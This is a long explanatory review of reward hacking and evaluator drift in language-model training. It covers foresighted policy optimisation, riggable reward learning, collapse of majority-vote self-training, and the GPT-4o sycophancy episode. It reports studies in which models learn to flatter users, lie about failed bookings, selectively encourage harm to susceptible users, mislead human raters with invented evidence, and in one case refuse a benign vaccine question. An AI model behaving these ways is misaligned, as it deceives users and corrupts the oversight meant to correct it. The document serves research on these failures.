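The reward model's learning rate doesn't affect where the short-sighted policy stops. The reward model stops changing when its score equals the true quality, whether it gets there in large or small steps. A faster reward model would reach the same poor result sooner, provided its steps weren't large enough to make it unstable. In the paper's proof, the weights also shrink slightly after each update, which makes the stopping point depend a little on the learning rate, but this effect is negligible with the simulation's settings.

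More varied data would help, even with a short-sighted policy. Labels on answers with an $s$ of 3, 4 and 5 would show that quality falls beyond the peak. To represent that peak, the reward model would have to be more flexible than a straight line.

### Adding foresight to training

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), which adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting $H$, which is impractical for a large model. Their relaxed version drops $H^{-1}$ and replaces the average gradient with the answer's own, so the policy trains on

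$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y)-u(y)\big)\,\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\gamma$ equals the learning rate, this is the score that the answer would have after one update on its own label. In the earlier example, an answer that scores 5 would earn 4.7 against the slow reward model and 3.5 against the fast one. Foresight therefore makes more difference when the evaluator adapts faster.

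But the relaxed correction uses $u(y)$, the true score that the reward model is meant to predict. When $\gamma\|\nabla r(y)\|^2$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $u(y)$, and the policy trains directly on the true score. An improvement from this version is therefore unsurprising, and may come as much from the extra information about true quality as from anticipating the reward model's next update.

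The first version of the paper, from May 2026, tried to avoid this by penalising every answer according to its squared gradient norm. The penalty ignores the direction of the error, so it discourages underrated answers as well as overrated ones. A later revision replaced the penalty with a "lookahead" correction, which compares the reward model before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score relative to a reference answer, the method treats the answer as still overrated. This is reasonable only when updates move scores towards the truth, which depends on honest labels.

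In the language-model experiment, the lookahead estimate correctly identified whether an answer was overrated or underrated in 92.7% of cases, and in 99.6% of the half with the largest errors. It changed which answer the policy trained on in 224 of 500 steps.

Changing the order of the updates can also provide some foresight. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes an online method that collects 64 comparisons, updates the reward model on them, and then uses the updated model to train the policy on the same answers, along with others that received no label. The policy's reward for a labelled answer therefore already reflects that label. By the reasoning above, this should include some of the immediate steering effect without extra calculation, although it does not account for effects on later rounds.

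### What the simulations found

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in a simulation with a linear reward model. Each answer was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected true quality. The reward model began with small random weights on the other 47. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy put more and more into those 47 numbers, and true quality fell while the predicted reward stayed high. The policy with the relaxed correction came close to the ideal answer.

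They then used a small neural network with two layers of 32 units as the reward model. Each answer consisted of ten numbers, and true quality again had a single sharp peak. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 steps, and the reward model received five newly labelled answers and trained on the 50 most recent. The standard policy moved towards the peak at first and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. The pattern held over five random seeds.

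The most informative experiments changed the reward model and kept the policy short-sighted. Collapse largely disappeared when the network had 256 units in each layer. The results below are for different buffer sizes with the original small network.

| Answers kept | Share of a full history after 4,000 rounds | Result with a short-sighted policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | collapse |
| 50 | 0.25% | collapse |
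| 500 | 2.5% | no consistent improvement |
| all, up to 20,000 | 100% | close to the best possible quality |

These results weaken the claim that short-sightedness causes collapse. The policy was equally short-sighted in every run, yet it did well when the reward model was larger or kept all its data. In this simulation, collapse also required a reward model that was too small to represent true quality and forgot most of what it had learned. The 500-answer buffer covered the last 100 rounds, so it probably contained mostly similar answers from a late stage of training. A full history also included answers from before the policy drifted.

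The experiments varied how much old data the reward model kept, which is different from how fast it updates, and they included no reported comparison of learning rates. But the two are hard to separate. If the reward model samples evenly from its data, keeping everything also makes it respond more slowly to the newest answers, because five new answers make up 10% of a 50-answer buffer but only 0.025% of a 20,000-answer history. The good result with a full history could therefore come from better coverage, a slower response, or both.

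The reweighting method from Ackermann and colleagues also retrains the reward model repeatedly as the policy changes, but it doesn't account for how a policy change will affect the next reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies repeated retraining with language models instead of simulated answers.

### When the mathematics fails

The derivation of the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Retraining then has only one possible result, which changes smoothly as the policy changes. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption for their neural network at 81 points during training, and it failed at every one because the loss curved downwards in at least one direction.

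The formula describes how a minimum moves, but these points weren't minima. A neural network can also reach different solutions from the same data, depending on where it starts and how it is trained, so the effect of one new answer may depend on the training procedure as well as the data.

They also compared the correction calculated with $H^{-1}$ to the relaxed one without it. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This suggests that the relaxation does little extra damage in this simulation. But the similarity doesn't show that either correction predicts what retraining does, because both come from a formula whose assumption has failed. A direct way to check would be to retrain the reward model with and without certain answers, and compare the change in scores with the prediction.

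The argument from the adjustable constant is more robust because it requires only that the reward model has stopped improving its average error on the policy's answers. It can therefore hold even when the loss has several low points, but it does not show which solution retraining will find.

### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, for 500 steps with one prompt per step. The policy wrote eight short answers to each prompt, and standard training selected the highest-scoring one. The two FPO versions added their correction before selecting. The policy then trained on the selected answer, and the reward model learned by comparing that answer with a reference answer, updating only its last layer.

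They tested the finished policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers, which were not labeled by policy.

| Method compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

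The lookahead result is more relevant because this version doesn't use true preferences when it selects an answer. It is also much weaker. With 443 decided comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 59%. This interval accounts only for chance variation between questions, not for variation between repeated trainings, because all the training runs used a single random seed.

The relaxed version had access to the true preference for all eight answers at each step, while standard training used only the label for the answer it selected. A fairer comparison would give standard training the same extra labels. The size of the advantage also depends on the evaluation. In the May version of the paper, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, relaxed FPO won 56.6% of decided comparisons. The penalty on gradient norms, which ignored the direction of the error, won 50.9% (140 wins to 135 losses).

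The "true" preferences came from a frozen copy of the model that the policy started from, which complicates the result further. This copy preferred whichever answer it assigned a higher probability, word by word. A correction towards those preferences therefore pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. That pull could reduce false answers even if anticipating the reward model had no benefit. The published comparisons involve only the three trained policies, so they don't show whether any of them was more truthful than the original model.

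The judge's instructions may also have favoured caution, because they were to penalise confident false statements. In the paper's examples, the relaxed policy sometimes declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify a person's DNA, it wouldn't give any information, while the standard policy correctly replied that none do. General ability hardly changed. All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

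## When the policy can influence the feedback itself

A policy that anticipates retraining tries to raise the labels its answers will get. This foresight corrects the policy only if the labels reflect the quality of the answers. If the policy can influence the raters, it can get higher labels without improving its answers.

Suppose the reward model again gives every answer the same score, but the policy now writes plain and persuasive answers equally often. Raters correctly give plain answers a 7, but they give persuasive answers a 9 when those deserve a 2. Retraining sets the score to the average rating, 8, but for a foresighted policy the effective reward is 9 for persuasive answers and 7 for plain ones. If the policy switches entirely to persuasive answers, retraining raises its score to 9, while average true quality falls from 4.5 to 2.

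A policy can also exploit raters without planning ahead. A more flexible reward model would learn from the same labels to score persuasive answers higher, and ordinary training would then train the policy to give more of them. A policy that plans ahead also has an incentive to act now for a better score later, for instance by making a rater more lenient towards the next answer.

### Choosing which parent to ask

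*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to value while acting on it. In its example, a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and accepts the answer completely. Success as a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is the right career. The child therefore gains more if the parent answers "banker".

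The paper defines two properties that a safe learning process should have. Learning is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with:

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \ \text{ is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions the agent considers possible after that history. This has to hold from every point in the interaction onwards. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the world $\mu$, which the agent can only discover:

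$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's learning process can be of either kind, or neither, depending on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | The child's learning is |
|---|---|
| The same thing, with both careers equally likely | uninfluenceable |
| Either career with equal chance, independently of each other | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | riggable |

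In the last case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, each parent is equally likely to say "banker", so the child can't make that answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the outcome still depends on whom the child asks.

Even when learning is unriggable, an agent can gain by reversing its intended goal. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the flip, it can take an action that makes it want the other side to win instead. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the learning is unriggable. The agent still gains by taking the action, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

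Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same best behaviour. In the child example, the construction sets the right reward to 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would answer "banker", and to half of each when they would disagree. If the mother says "banker", averaging over the father's two possible answers gives the banker reward.

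The arithmetic is correct, but no parent means "minus half a doctor". The theorem is about averages, and the chess player would still play to lose.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's 9 points beat a doctor's 1. Asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career, 10 against 9 for banking and 1 against 0 for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions leads the agent to make such a choice.

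### The counterfactual remedy

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by making the agent's goal depend on what would have happened without its interference. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing that if its goal is instead to maximise what people would have written if they had never switched it on.

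Formally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$ and works out what the agent would have learned by following it in each possible world:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

They tested this on a small grid where the agent can walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step costs 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as the truth. The standard agent instead gives each career half weight until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it hears.

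| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true value | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps fetching an answer it could already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because either parent would say "doctor". It takes the money instead, which it values at half of 10. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, although only the mother's answer counts.

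These agents change their minds completely after one answer. Slower learning would weaken their incentive to seek a favourable one. Suppose that in the first row an answer moved the agent only a fraction $k$ of the way from 50/50 to certainty. The agent would then value visiting the mother at $4.5 + 5k$ and going straight to the money at 4.9, so it would choose the visit only if $k$ were above 0.08. Rigging a slow enough learner therefore isn't worthwhile here, but the threshold is low because the visit itself sacrifices only 0.4 in value.

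The remedy is hard to apply to a chatbot because developers would need to know how raters would have judged an answer if training had never taught the policy to please them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

### Votes among the policy's own answers

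The policy has the most influence over the feedback when it supplies the labels itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, without an answer key. The model generated 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the label. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. This evaluator updates completely whenever the policy changes and keeps no old data.

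On two of three training sets, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as much as it did when training on true answers. On DAPO, a more difficult set of 17,398 problems, accuracy kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The vote-based reward jumped just as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent text, and this won every vote because its answers were always the same.

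According to a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), training on votes for a single problem pushes the probability of the policy's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports the same tendency in Qwen2.5-7B. The share of solutions agreeing with the majority rose much faster under vote labels than under true labels, but accuracy did not benefit.

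In these runs the evaluator changed and its labels were often wrong, so either could have caused the collapse. In an experiment that helps separate the two causes, Shafayat and colleagues collected votes from the original model once, stored them, and trained on those labels throughout. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the updating version's. The stored labels came from the model before it had improved, so they were presumably no more accurate than later votes near the peak. Wrong labels alone therefore don't explain the collapse.

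This is close to the counterfactual remedy, because each stored label is the answer the model would have given if training had never begun. But the experiment compares full updating with no updating, so it doesn't show what would happen if the evaluator updated more slowly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes an intermediate design called Co-Rewarding, which uses a slowly updated teacher. Co-Rewarding also rewards agreement across related questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of update speed either. According to the survey, consensus does not independently guarantee correctness.

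### Why some wrong labels do little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why training on votes can work even though a wrong majority rewards wrong answers. All the problems in a batch change the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether the errors on different problems push the parameters in the same direction.

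If 100 wrong labels each push the policy one unit in unrelated directions, together they push it about 10 units. If they share a direction, they push it 100. The paper measures the sideways part of the update, relative to the size of the correct update. As batches grow, it approaches

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how well each group aligns across problems. With unrelated errors, $\rho_e$ is zero and the sideways part vanishes. With 30% wrong labels whose errors are as large and as well aligned as the correct gradients, it stays at 0.3 however large the batch.

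The measurements fit this account. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. In all five models tested, errors from majority votes at the start of training were about as unrelated to one another as errors from a random reward.

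But the result describes one update at a time. Training on true answers still ended ahead of training on votes, and Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail on widely held misconceptions or on problems that training revisits until errors build up. Their analysis may also explain the collapse on DAPO, though they didn't test this. When the policy answers "1" to every problem, all the problems share the same error, so it no longer cancels out.

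The harm from wrong labels also depends on the policy's prior knowledge. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, corrupted the labels of a chosen fraction of training problems. Qwen models still performed well in mathematics, which had featured heavily in their earlier training. Llama did worse in mathematics, and Qwen did worse on unfamiliar graph problems, once at least half the labels were corrupted. These labels never changed in response to the policy, so label errors can do harm even when the feedback doesn't adapt.

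### Self-labelled updates that improved both models

Mutual-Taught is the best evidence that self-labelling doesn't have to end badly. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Shi, Huang and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy against an existing reward model. They then had the old and new policies answer the same prompts, labelled the new policy's answer as the better one without using human labellers, and updated the reward model on those pairs. They used the updated reward model for another round of policy training.

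On AlpacaEval 2, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three rounds of similar training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%, although that training used more of the data for the policy. After two updates, the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a separate set of comparisons, rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The updated reward model was also better for training a different policy, Mistral 7B, which reached 46.8% instead of 42.0%. This means that some of what the reward model learned was not specific to the policy that supplied its data.

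The reward model changed, and some of its training labels must have been wrong, since a newer policy doesn't improve every answer. Several safeguards limited the damage. The reward model trained on a mixture of old-versus-new pairs and comparisons labelled by the original reward model. Each retraining started from the original parameters, so parameter errors didn't carry over directly. The researchers also discarded pairs where the existing reward model strongly preferred the old answer, and chose the best saved version of the policy before collecting labels from it.

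The labelling rule fails when the policy gets worse. In a longer run with four policy updates, the AlpacaEval win rate went from 34.7% to 41.0%, 44.9% and then 40.3%. The reward model still scored the fourth policy's answers higher than the third's on 57.7% of prompts. Without a safeguard, the rule would have labelled the worse policy's answers as better. This didn't happen because Shi and colleagues had set training to stop when the share of prompts favouring the newer policy fell below 60%. They based that threshold on the win rate in the first update, so another run might need a different one.

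### Users who reward agreement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

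Here developers changed the evaluator by adding a signal that was consistently biased toward agreement, because users sometimes approve of agreement for its own sake. OpenAI's account does not show the policy influencing the evaluator, and it gives no figures for the new signal's weight. It is also an early assessment of several changes made at once, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data.

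OpenAI's checks failed to stop the update. It did well in a trial with a small number of users, but that trial also relied on what users liked. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update because of the positive user results.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the approval and disapproval of simulated users, played by other language models. After each round of training, the latest model held new conversations and trained on the new ratings. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted that, and to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded.

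Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement in a therapy-like conversation, the policy learned to recognise them from details about their character and gave it only to them. It behaved well with everyone else, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model. An evaluator that pools ratings from all users could therefore look accurate on average while rewarding harm to a few of them.

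The simulated users' parameters and instructions stayed the same between rounds, so over repeated training the model mostly learned to exploit a fixed evaluator that gave bad labels. In one task, though, the model could influence later ratings. A user unsure about trying something harmful could act on the model's advice, have a good experience and rate its next reply more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where the model should have more to gain from influencing later ratings, but training was unstable and harm didn't increase significantly.

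The researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, but this helped only partly. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned a subtler way to avoid bad ratings. It talked users out of booking, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination.

### A judge that shares the writer's history

A language model's judgments can change without any training, because they depend on the text it has already read. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as both author and judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author revised it. Three human annotators, from a team of 23, also scored each version without seeing the others.

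When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw only the current essay gave scores close to the human ones. Both judges had the same parameters and scored the same essays, so the inflation came from the history of the exchange.

The researchers also gave each role either one or three previous rounds of history. Scores diverged clearly when author and judge had the same number of rounds, and more so with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap wasn't statistically significant. So the amount of history the judge had was not enough to explain the inflation, since scores were clearly inflated when both roles had one round but not when the judge had three and the author had one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to make the same mistakes. With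 23 starting essays in each setting, a moderate gap could have gone undetected.

This evaluator did change, and its scores became less accurate as it did. But the history contained the judge's earlier comments and scores as well as the author's essays, so the inflation might come partly from the judge rewarding the author for following its advice. An experiment could test this by replacing the judge's past comments with neutral ones. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human scores for its later essays rose. Both models are old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

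### Raters who run out of time

Human raters also become less accurate when a policy learns what convinces them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using programming problems and questions about long passages, whose correct answers they could check. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies against three rewards. Two were reward models trained on human judgments. The third was based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

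After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the model produced an answer or program before or after training. In all three cases, approval rose but correctness barely did.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
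|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Raters spent slightly longer on programs after the policy was trained (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers, and their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the raters' own tests.

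The evaluator used for training stayed fixed, so the raters' verdicts never influenced it. The policy learned to exploit its reward, and what it learned also misled people. A policy trained directly on correctness misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

Updating a reward model on these ratings would still be dangerous. With the general reward model, raters approved 70.2% of the wrong answers in the comparison. Taking a majority vote among several raters could make this worse. If each wrong answer had that same chance of approval and raters erred independently, a majority of three would approve 79%. A reward model retrained on such ratings would learn to value the techniques that had misled people. Longer time limits might help, but Wen and colleagues didn't test how the limits affected their results.

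### Is speed the cause?

The cases differ in whether the evaluator changed, but in all of them at least some of its labels or scores were wrong.

| Case | When the evaluator changed | Errors in labels or scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, current votes | every step | wrong majorities | gains, then collapse on DAPO |
| Shafayat and colleagues, stored votes | never | wrong majorities | gains, stable |
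| Shi and colleagues | between policy updates | newer answers that were worse | both models improved |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | once, by developers | approval of agreement | sycophancy |
| Williams and colleagues | only within conversations | approval of harm or lies | manipulation and deception |
| Pan and colleagues | every round, through its history | inflated scores | worse essays in the last GPT-3.5 round |
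| Wen and colleagues | never | reward for convincing errors | more persuasive wrong answers |

Harm doesn't require fast updating, since training on fixed rewards was enough to produce policies that misled raters. Mutual-Taught shows that updating on the policy's own answers isn't always harmful either. But the two voting experiments show that updating can turn tolerable errors into a collapse. Speed is therefore better understood as amplifying label error than as a separate cause of harm, with one condition.

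A simple calculation makes the condition clear. Suppose an evaluator overrates flattery by an amount $b$. The policy flatters more in response, and this biases the next labels by $cb$. If each update moves the evaluator a fraction $k$ of the way towards the new labels, its bias becomes

$$b_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - k(1-c)\big)\,b$$

With unbiased labels, $c$ is zero. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the labels are biased but less so than the evaluator, so updating helps. If $c$ is above 1, each update makes the evaluator worse. The table shows the evaluator's bias after five updates, starting from 1.

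| Bias passed on to labels, $c$ | Slow evaluator, $k=0.1$ | Fast evaluator, $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.28 | 3.05 |

A fast evaluator does better in the first two rows and much worse in the last. Which row applies depends on whether exploiting the evaluator makes the labels err further in the same direction, not on the share of wrong labels. This could happen if a persuasive style misled most raters, but it wouldn't happen if their mistakes were random.

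None of these experiments measured $c$, and it probably isn't constant. Votes on DAPO seem to have behaved as if $c$ were below 1 for several hundred steps and above 1 afterwards. Developers could estimate $c$ by training policies against evaluators with different known biases, then comparing ordinary labels for the policies' answers with labels from people given more time and better tools.

Slow updating has a separate advantage if $c$ might be above 1, because it gives developers more time to notice a growing bias. This helps only if they have a source of judgment that doesn't share the bias. For GPT-4o, the user trial shared it, but the expert testers who felt that something was off were at least partly independent of it.

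## Experiments that compare fixed and updated evaluators

### A formula for repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues kept each reward model fixed in their 2022 experiments, but they used the results to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose developers stop several times during training, collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, and train a new reward model. If the policy moves a total distance $d$ (the square root of KL distance) in $k$ equal rounds, each round covers $d/k$. By the formula for a single fixed reward model, each round then adds

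$$\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big)$$

to the gold score. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

The last term, $\beta d \log k$, is the benefit of retraining. With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ and a total distance of 20, the predictions are as follows.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Final gold score |
|---|---|---|
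| 1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.56 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8.33 |

A single run loses almost all its gains by the end. Shorter rounds do better because the gold score under any one reward model peaks at a distance of 7.4, and each new reward model lets the policy raise the score again. But retraining the reward model doesn't help if the rounds are too long. At a distance of 25 per round, every round would lower the gold score by about 1.1.

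The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model has to be as reliable near the latest policy's answers as the first was near the starting policy's. It also assumes that the distances from each round can be added together, which is plausible when every round pushes the policy in the same direction. If the directions differ, the total distance can be shorter than the sum, just as someone who walks 5 miles north and then 5 miles east ends up 7.1 miles from the start.

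Gao and colleagues note that retraining doesn't affect the losses captured by $\alpha$. They attribute these losses to random error in the scores, which puts some answers among the highest-scoring by luck, and a new reward model has random errors too.

The formula also predicts that the gold score grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail below some minimum distance per round but did not estimate that distance. An evaluator that updates at every training step has very short rounds, so the formula is least reliable for the fastest evaluators.

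### Four rounds with simulated labels

In 2025, Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining with small, openly available models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters and provided the gold score.

In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large model labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model from the same initial parameters and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds.

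In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL distance passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at those distances, even when the reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons. The runs that used only those comparisons had the same number of labels, starting policy and amount of training as the first round, so the improvement came from labelling different answers. This is good evidence that updating on a policy's own outputs reduces static exploitation when the labels are sound.

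Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better still, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, those reward models had four times as much data. Wolf and colleagues also tried sampling from all the rounds without increasing the total, and this did only slightly better than using the newest batch. Most of the benefit of keeping old data therefore seems to have come from having more data. The benefit may be smaller for developers with more labels, because Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

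The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most methods the gains levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method. Combining old and new reward models didn't beat keeping all the data, although averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close with the larger reward models.

Policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting did much worse. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the same kind of reward model worked well for policies that restarted. Wolf and colleagues suggest that prolonged training had made the policy's answers less varied, so further training had few different answers to learn from. They also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result. This improved the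 average steadily, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover.

These results fit poorly with the formula, which describes a policy that continues from round to round. They also support updating the reward model faster. If a policy can't recover after exploiting an error for thousands of steps, correcting the error at the end of the round is too late.

Repeated retraining also isn't guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that guarantees convergence if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, but reinforcement learning doesn't ensure this. Convergence wouldn't guarantee good answers either. In the linear example based on the work of Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model stopped changing when the policy had reached half the best possible quality.

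The policy in these experiments could not influence the simulated rater's judgments, so the results do not show what happens when the policy can mislead whoever provides the labels.

### Updating at every step in mathematics

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) updated the reward model after every policy step instead of every few thousand steps. They trained two small language models, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), on 10,000 mathematics problems. The reward model took the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution as input, and estimated whether the solution was correct.

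A program can also compare final answers, but it often rejects correct answers in an unusual format. On one test set, 345 of the 360 answers it approved were correct, but it rejected another 204 correct answers, so only its approvals are reliable. At each step, Hong and colleagues take one of the policy's approved solutions and have a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to prefer the original.

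With a fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model kept updating, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The paper's final results give a lower MATH500 accuracy for the fixed reward model, 29.7%, and the paper does not reconcile this with the training curve. Both figures show that training with the fixed reward model clearly failed, and Llama failed in the same way.

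But a fixed evaluator didn't always fail. Training only on the output of the program, which stayed fixed, gave 57.55% on MATH500. Across five benchmarks, Qwen averaged 57.5% with the program and 58.0% with the updated reward model, a difference that could be due to chance variation between training runs. Cooper mainly made a learned reward model about as safe to train on as the program that supplied its labels.

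Throughout training, the updated reward model's accuracy stayed near 89.7% on VerifyBench, a separate set of solutions by other models. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that constant updating didn't destabilise it. But the fixed reward model scored 89.4% there and still failed, so accuracy on other models' solutions is a poor guide to how well a reward model will withstand a policy trained against it.

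It is also unclear exactly why the updates helped. The wrong solutions in the training pairs are rewritten versions of correct ones, so the reward model never trains directly on the policy's own exploits. If none of the policy's solutions to a problem pass the program's check, the reward model isn't updated on that problem. A policy that exploited the reward model on every problem would therefore stop the updates entirely. This didn't happen, perhaps because the updates began before any exploit had spread.

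### A discriminator that waits for the policy

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Fixed reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody, and the policy learned to repeat a few simple chords that rarely clashed.

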